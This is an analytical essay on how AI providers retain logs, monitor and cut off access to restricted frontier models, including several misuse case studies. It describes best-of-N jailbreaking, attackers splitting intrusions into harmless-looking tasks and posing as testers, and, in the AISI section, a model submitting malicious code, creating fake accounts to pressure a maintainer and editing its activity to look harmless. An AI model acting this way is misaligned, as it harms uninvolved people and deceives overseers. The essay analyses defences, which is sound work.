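Anthropic next stores the prompt and the answer for at least 30 days, according to *Covered Models*, its help page on the models it considers riskier than their predecessors. It then deletes the text automatically, unless the text is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. The rule also applies when customers reach the model through another company's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent platform, the stored text stays in that cloud.

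Automated systems examine the stored text, and by default no Anthropic employee can read it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can get audit logs of this access, so they don't have to rely entirely on Anthropic's word.

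### Why Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic

The 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Many business customers had zero data retention until then. They could keep it for older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones.

Anthropic's main reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 300 of them would give the attacker about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

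This example is a weaker argument for storing prompts than it first appears. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention, and several hundred blocked requests in a burst would probably stand out in those results. The argument is stronger for attacks in which each step looks harmless, because there may be no flags to count. An intruder might ask for a list of a company's servers on Monday, help with a password script on Wednesday and a way to compress large files on Friday. Anthropic says that spying and data-extortion campaigns become apparent only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together.

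Stolen keys are another reason to keep records. A thief's individual requests may look ordinary, but a change in how the account is used could reveal the theft, and the provider needs records of past use to notice a change.

Anthropic also wants to reduce false alarms, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A request for attack code looks less alarming if the previous two weeks of traffic show an orderly test of one client's website. This context matters more for vetted security firms than for most customers, since much of their legitimate work resembles an attack.

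These reasons justify keeping some history, but they don't establish that 30 days is the right amount. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues only for a "meaningful period of time". A patient attacker could spread the work over two months, and a provider that keeps logs for 30 days would delete the records of the first steps before the attacker took the last ones.

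### Why customers objected

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under the June rule, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which cites privacy rules including the EU's data protection law. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says a bank that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them. Some companies must also restrict who sees privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, so an Anthropic reviewer can't simply open a flagged conversation.

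Others worried about exposing secrets unrelated to privacy law. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

This objection is especially strong for vetted security partners. They use the model to find flaws in important software, and their prompts and its answers may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Thirty days of that traffic would be very valuable to a thief, so a provider that stores it to catch misuse must also protect it from theft.

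In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt something similar. OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule. That month it said a new technique would let it serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

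### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, 2026. The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software still checks the data for misuse. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks.

If a bank uses EFS, its prompts and answers go into storage that it controls, where it can encrypt them with its own keys and set the rules for access. Automated systems then check a rolling window of this traffic for, among other things, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen keys. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the bank's security team. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts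 or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in the bank's storage. Once the data is in that storage, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.

This addresses most of the objections about who holds and reads the data. The provider's software still has access to the data, because it has to decrypt text to scan it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this point about both companies' systems and notes that, when it appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

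For trusted access, the more serious drawback is that the customer investigates itself. This works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose key has been stolen. The bank wants to know about the theft, and its staff can quickly find out whether an employee made the requests. But if a security firm's managers are using the model to break into a competitor, the alert goes to the people responsible. The Pentagon has a similar problem when it lets partners in war zones count their own missiles.

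Anthropic would still have some evidence of its own, because its real-time classifiers continue to check requests. In its announcement, Anthropic says that EFS sends alerts directly to customers, but not whether Anthropic also gets a copy. If it doesn't, it could miss the slow, many-step attacks that were its reason for keeping data, at least when the customer doesn't want to report them.

EFS is still new. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on November 24 that the first customers had it, and the next day Pogorelec described it as a public beta. It was available on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's cloud was to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its systems.

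While they wait, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic can withdraw this temporary exemption, including in response to misuse. The exemption described on its help page does not cover the Mythos models, so the ordinary 30-day rule would apply to the security firm in the example unless the firm's agreement with Anthropic sets different terms.

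### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers can apply for zero data retention, but OpenAI still keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it.

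Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention. A customer that has both must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's counterpart to EFS, to use GPT-6 Cyber. The customer stores its own data, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests.

The main difference is who receives the details of a problem. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer may then share the underlying text to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

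This is better suited to catching a dishonest partner, because the partner can't withhold the alert. But when a firm's approved job is to write attack code, OpenAI learns very little from a label such as "severe, cyber" and has to ask the firm for more information.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models. Under "Private Retention", it stores the content encrypted on its own systems, and no person reviews it unless the law requires that. Under "Safety Retention", which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. In both cases OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. The notice gives a guilty customer time to stop, as Germany's announced weapons inspections do, so withdrawal is probably better at preventing further abuse than at gathering evidence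 of it.

### What logs can and cannot prove

A full log is good evidence of what passed between an account and a model, but whether a vetted partner broke the rules depends mostly on events outside that exchange.

| Question | What a full log can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The account, the key and perhaps the network address | Who sat at the keyboard |
| What did they get? | The prompt and the answer | What they did with the answer |
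| What did an AI agent do? | The tools it called on the provider's side | What happened on computers the provider doesn't run |
| Was it allowed? | Any explanation the user gave | Whether the target's owner agreed |

Agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, complicate the third question. If an agent works on the customer's computer, the model's answer contains a command, the customer's software runs it, and the result comes back in the next request. The provider can log the command and the reported result. But the customer's software could omit or change the result, so the log proves only what the provider received.

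Even tools that run on the provider's side may leave an incomplete record. OpenAI runs temporary computers for agents and deletes each computer's files when that computer expires or someone deletes it. When an agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to the data.

The customer often has better evidence about its own staff than the provider does. It may know who was on duty, which laptop made the request and which client the work was for, though it may have to record the conversations itself. Anthropic offers an activity feed that customers can connect to their security software, but for its developer platform the feed leaves out prompts and responses.

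### When a tester and an intruder send the same request

Suppose a bank hires a tester, who asks a model for code to get past the bank's login page. An intruder sends the same words to the same model and gets the same code. The two log entries could differ only in the account, the time and the network address.

If the intruder stole the firm's key, those differences may be enough to reveal the theft. The request might arrive at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no staff. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's default list of approved network addresses would probably block that request, so the intruder would have to go through the firm's own network.

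An intruder who works for the firm is harder to detect. He has a valid login, sits in the usual office and has asked for similar code many times, but the bank never hired him to test its website. The log may contain nothing that distinguishes him from an honest colleague, in which case even a reviewer who read every word would have no good reason to suspect him or to clear him.

A signed scope of work would help, because it lists the systems the client allows a tester to attack, the dates and the permitted methods. If the bank isn't on any of the firm's current scopes, the request is suspicious. But like an end-user certificate, a scope can be false, so the provider would have to check with the bank, using contact details it found independently. The provider also can't compare a request with the scope unless it knows whose system is involved, and a tester can paste in the code of a login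 page without naming its owner.

The provider could instead ask the tester to prove control over the target, for example by having a random code from the provider placed in a file on the bank's website. The bank's staff can add the code for an honest tester, but they ordinarily wouldn't do so for an outsider. An intruder who has already broken into the web server could add the file himself, so the check works best before any attack has begun. It also takes time, which a company in an emergency may not have.

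Neither kind of evidence would reveal a tester who has the bank's permission but later breaks the agreement by selling what he finds, because the request, the target and the dates would all match what was agreed.

OpenAI requires permission from the target's owner, but its list of what it may ask applicants for does not include a scope of work for each target or proof of control. Anthropic relies on a promise from in-house teams that someone with authority approves each test. Neither requirement gives the provider anything to check a particular request against.

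A provider has reasonable grounds for not collecting more. A busy firm may test dozens of systems a month, and its clients may not want an AI company to know which ones. The provider could limit the burden by asking for the document only after an alert, when a refusal or a slow answer would itself be informative. OpenAI's contract already allows this.

### An investigation that starts on day 60

The bank may not discover a break-in for weeks. Suppose the intruder got the code on day 0, and the bank finds it on day 60 and sends a copy to the provider. The provider would want to search its logs for the account that received the code.

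If no automated system flagged the request, both companies' standard rules would normally have removed the text by then. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. The records of abuse that remain at day 60 are therefore mostly ones the monitor had already flagged, even though a victim's report is most useful for finding abuse the monitor missed.

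| Arrangement | Unflagged text on day 60 | What else may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard | Deleted | Flagged text |
| Anthropic, temporary zero retention | Never stored | Classifier results |
| Anthropic, EFS | With the customer, if the customer kept it | Safety Cases |
| OpenAI, standard | Deleted | Text that OpenAI had a legal or protective reason to keep |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Never stored | Account and usage records |
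| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | With the customer, if the customer kept it | The category and severity of any alert |

Investigators can recover more if the intruder used the model for longer. Each request has its own 30-day retention period, so if he worked from day 0 to day 45, an investigation on day 60 could still recover about the last two weeks of requests. Opening a safety investigation stops Anthropic's automatic deletion of the text involved. Investigators might identify the account from those two weeks of requests, but they might not learn how the attack began or who else he attacked in the first month.

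Without the text, the provider could look for approved accounts that were active on day 0 and compare their network addresses, if it still has them, with those in the bank's records. This could narrow the search, but it would be weak evidence against any one user, since many honest testers would also have been working that day.

EFS could make longer searches possible, because customers can store the data under their own retention policies, according to The Stack. A bank that kept a year of records might trace a thief who used its key. If the customer is the suspect, the provider has to ask it for the evidence, and a customer that controls the storage may be able to delete or alter the records before answering.

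One remedy is to keep all logs for longer, but 90 days of logs would hold about three times as much confidential text as 30 days, and thieves could steal that text or courts could demand it. In 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that its zero-retention customers were unaffected, because it had never stored their data.

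## How has access to restricted AI leaked or been abused?

Keeping logs for 30 days helps only if somebody notices a problem in time to search them. Four cases that became public between November 2025 and August 2026 give some idea of who notices and how soon. Two involved models that Anthropic had restricted. In the other two, users with ordinary access to Claude lied about who they were or what they were doing, which a trusted-access program also has to deal with.

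### Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it promised to limit Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organizations doing defensive work (Tech Brew, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Most of the details come from Bloomberg. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member of the group worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to get in. The members also had to guess where the model was hosted, which they did using information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group reportedly still had access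 when the story appeared.

Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos that day. The claim that its members had used it regularly but never for cybersecurity is less well supported, because they had an obvious reason to describe their behavior as harmless.

Anthropic confirmed to reporters only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It made these statements in the first days after the story, while the investigation was still open.

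If Bloomberg's dates are right, the access lasted at least 14 days, and it became public because somebody talked to a journalist. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring had not found the group, though it doesn't prove this. If the group gave the model only harmless tasks, as The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports, citing Bloomberg, a misuse classifier would have had little misuse to detect, and Anthropic would have needed to notice that the wrong people were connecting.

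The contractor's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models, so vetting the Glasswing partners more carefully would not have prevented this access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access too, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He is right that having so many users makes a leak likely. If each of 2,000 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing access in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 86 percent. But this group had a member with a working login, so its access does not support Lindner's further claim that if a random online forum could get in, China already had.

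It is unclear whether Anthropic introduced its current login rules for approved organizations because of this incident, or whether those rules apply to the contractors who test its models.

### Spies who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computers. The operators had ordinary access, not access through a trusted-access program, and Anthropic had not loosened any safeguards for them. The only protections against this misuse were Claude's training to refuse harmful work and the company's general monitoring.

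Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The report doesn't give the evidence for this attribution, so readers have to rely on the company's judgment. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group breached a handful of them.

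The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, so Claude never received the whole plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and breaking in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also made up some results, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

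Anthropic says it detected the attack because it was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Speed is a useful warning sign for an ordinary account, but it would be a much poorer one for a vetted security firm, whose own automated tests might run just as fast.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims and the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect automated attacks earlier. Anthropic does not say when the operation began, so outsiders can't work out how long it ran unnoticed, but some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic noticed it.

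A trusted-access program is supposed to check for the kind of lie the operators told. OpenAI's business check, for example, would probably have stopped a group that had no evidence for its story. But a state agency could register a real company or steal the login of one that had already passed.

### 24,000 false accounts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI developers of getting around that rule to distill Claude into their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which again had ordinary access.

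| Developer | Exchanges | What linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

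The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The individual prompts also looked ordinary. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. This supports the practice of investigating linked groups of accounts instead of judging each account alone. Anthropic also had help from other companies, which had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms.

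Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic put out a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic gives no start date for any of the three campaigns, so the delay before detection is unknown here too.

According to Anthropic, the developers mostly bought access from proxy services instead of opening the accounts themselves. These services resell Claude and other models to customers who can't get them directly. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

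The arms-trade equivalent is a broker who uses many front companies to order goods for buyers who would be refused under their own names. In both trades, the supplier does best by looking for what the fronts have in common, such as an address or a source of payment. But a false software account may need little more than an email address and a means of payment, whereas a front company for weapons needs registration papers and often a plausible warehouse. Anthropic found that when it banned one account, another took its place. Requiring proof of identity and a business check would make 20,000 false accounts far more expensive to set up, but it would do less to stop someone who needs only one.

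None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. That makes Anthropic's account more plausible. Anthropic went further and argued that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Counting exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips.

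In response, Anthropic built tools to detect distillation and coordinated accounts, and began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which it said people exploited most often to set up false accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the security research accounts had reduced safeguards, but the abuse of these programs is a sign that special access for researchers attracts people who pretend to be researchers.

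### The test that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AI companies trust it enough to let it switch off their cyber classifiers so it can measure a model's full abilities. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. Each model had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools.

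AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that between July 25 and 28, a model took action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions online for reusing its accounts, which later runs found and followed.

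The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

AISI's own security staff discovered the problem on the morning of July 28, when their monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behavior had begun on July 25, so up to three days passed before anyone at AISI noticed. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran.

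AISI had not asked for any of this, and concluded that the model was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in other runs where it had what it needed. AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

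An instruction might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

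An explicit prohibition helped a great deal but did not always work. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally be in the task prompt, where it might carry more weight. Five of the six other models they tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, though the researchers suspect it behaved better partly because it recognized that it might be being tested.

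The same study found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which many human programmers also use. A monitor that relies on logs may clear an attack if it accepts such an explanation.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, reviewed how it designs them, and resumed most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

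AISI rightly stresses that the public does not use these models under its test conditions. But iTnews reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to vetted partners by invitation only, and without the classifiers built into its public counterpart. A partner that let the model work alone with an open internet connection would have come fairly close to AISI's setup.

AISI was not the only tester with this problem. Five days before AISI's report came out, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment connected them anyway.

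### Classifying the four cases

| Case | Access | Kind of violation | Who found it | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Restricted | Transfer, and probably security | Outsiders: Bloomberg and its source | Reportedly 14 days |
| Spying operation | Ordinary | Purpose | The provider's monitoring | Unknown |
| Distillation | Ordinary | Transfer, through resellers | The provider's monitoring, with help from other companies | Unknown |
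| AISI test | Restricted | None of the three | The vetted partner's monitoring | Up to 3 days |

The labels fit the ordinary-access cases only approximately. Arms law is written for cases where a supplier approved a buyer who then broke a promise, but Anthropic had not vetted the spies or the holders of the false accounts as a trusted-access program would. The labels fit the Mythos Preview case better. People whom Anthropic had not approved got in through a contractor's login, which is a transfer. The incident was probably also a security violation, since a leaked hint and a good guess should not be enough to find a restricted model.

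Anthropic's monitoring found both of the ordinary-access cases but, as far as public accounts show, neither of the restricted ones. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and companies have more reason to publicize abuse they caught than abuse they missed. Still, a plausible explanation is that the spies and the distillers sent so many requests that their traffic stood out, while the Discord group was small and reportedly did nothing alarming. Much of the abuse that a trusted-access program has to worry about would look more like the Discord group's activity.

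The AISI case is the hardest to classify. AISI was an approved user with an approved purpose, it did not pass the model to anyone, and no outsider gained its access. The model attacked systems whose owners had not agreed to a test, which could count as a purpose violation. But that would treat AISI like a tester who deliberately breaks into a stranger's server, although its staff neither wanted the attack nor knew about it. The case could also count as a security violation, but that category covers failures to keep other people from getting to the item, and AISI's failure was that it did not stop the model from attacking other people's systems.

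The AISI case fits better in a fourth category, containment failure, in which an approved user working on an approved task does not keep the model's actions within that task. Arms-export rules have had little need for this category because a stored missile does not choose its own target. The usual remedies don't address this kind of failure. A stricter identity check would still have approved AISI, and AISI would have sincerely signed a promise of lawful use. A provider worried about containment has to ask a partner how it runs the model, including what the model can reach on the internet and whether anything can stop it while it is working.

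## What does cutting off access achieve?

When a buyer misuses a weapon, the exporter can refuse further deliveries, spare parts and repairs, but it seldom gets back what it has delivered. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus with American weapons that it had promised to use only for purposes such as self-defense. Congress imposed an arms embargo in February 1975. The embargo hurt the Turkish forces, which relied on American parts, but Turkey did not withdraw and still has troops in Cyprus. In July 1975 Turkey took control of American military installations on its territory, including posts that monitored the Soviet Union. Congress loosened the embargo within months and repealed it in 1978.

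An AI provider can cut off access by refusing the next request, whereas an arms exporter that stops supplying spare parts has to wait for the existing ones to wear out. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer within hours.

### The order of June 12

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.

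The ban applied to organizations incorporated abroad and to people who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, whether or not they were in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The concern apparently began with Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

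The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If those tests were sound, the technique gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

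Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report to that effect, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

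### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic cut off Americans even though Commerce had not ordered it to, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A provider can easily close one account, but cutting off a group of people is much harder if the provider never recorded who belongs to it. Many of them may not have accounts, because they use the model through software that other companies have built it into. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns customers that foreign employees may reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. If a hospital in Ohio sent all its requests with one key, Anthropic would see only an American customer, even if a Canadian nurse had typed some of them.

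Ordinary vetting would not have solved this. OpenAI asks individual applicants for government identification, but a driver's license usually doesn't prove citizenship. The company may also approve a firm without identifying every employee who will use the model.

When access was partly restored on June 26, it went to organizations, and Anthropic already knew which ones had Mythos 5. A provider can cut off some users quickly only if it has already separated them, for example by customer, country or project. OpenAI's API partly does this by giving each Daybreak project its own keys, so one team can lose access while the others keep working. OpenAI tells customers to allow up to about 15 minutes for such a change to take effect.

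Dividing users more finely requires more personal data. To be ready for another order like this one, a provider would have to collect the nationality of everyone who uses each key, including its customers' employees. It would then be holding a lot of sensitive information for an order that may never come.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that its Bureau of Industry and Security applies to dual-use goods, software and technology. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that the company needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires. The bureau had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

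Two kinds of transaction covered by the regulations might apply. One is sending a controlled item out of the United States. The other is a "deemed export", which means releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. For example, showing secret chip designs to a visiting engineer could qualify.

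The main argument against the order is that a user of a hosted model receives neither the model nor its technology. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights, source code and design stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export.

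The government would probably answer that distillation can give a foreign laboratory some of what it would get from the technology itself. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers have helped make this argument plausible.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An engineer can sometimes recover the source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model shouldn't count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

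This is a good argument against a ban on everyone, but it would be less convincing against a narrower order, since the distillation Anthropic described involved millions of exchanges. That risk hardly explains why a Canadian nurse can't ask one question, but it might justify limits on very heavy use or on customers linked to a rival laboratory.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build one might therefore count as technology, and the user would clearly have received it. But Commerce required a license for the two models, not for particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items those answers would help someone build.

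The order was also weak because Commerce cited a section of the regulations about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument works best as a fallback. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving its technology, then Anthropic had already released that technology to the public. The argument wouldn't help with Mythos 5, which was never released to the public.

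Rozenshtein calls the legal authority "plausible", while the Harvard Law Review calls it "novel and uncertain". Their views differ less than these words suggest, because Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use of a model is itself an export.

### A lawsuit, a bill and a rule

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts less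 than three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it.

Congress could settle the matter. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover such access. The vote supports his reading, though one chamber's opinion would not bind a court.

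According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the House version of the bill extends to software that customers use over the internet, which could give Commerce clear authority over access to American AI models. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

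Commerce has since adopted a rule on remote access, but its Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as addressing advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule regulates the chips in the data center, Commerce doesn't have to call each remote session an export. The rule doesn't settle whether asking a hosted model a question counts as an export.

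A provider that decides to cut off its own customer doesn't need to answer that question, because its power comes from the contract.

### What the user keeps

Closing an account stops new answers. It does nothing about the old ones.

| What the user already has | After the account closes | What might still help |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws the model found | The user can exploit them until someone fixes them | Telling the software's maker, if the logs reveal the flaws |
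| Attack code and other copied answers | They still work, and the user can pass them on | Giving defenders samples so that they can recognize the code |
| Methods the user learned | The user remembers them | Very little |
| A model distilled from the answers | It runs on the user's own computers | Very little, though newer models may overtake it |
| Weights that a partner holds | They run without the provider | A legal demand to delete them, which is hard to verify |

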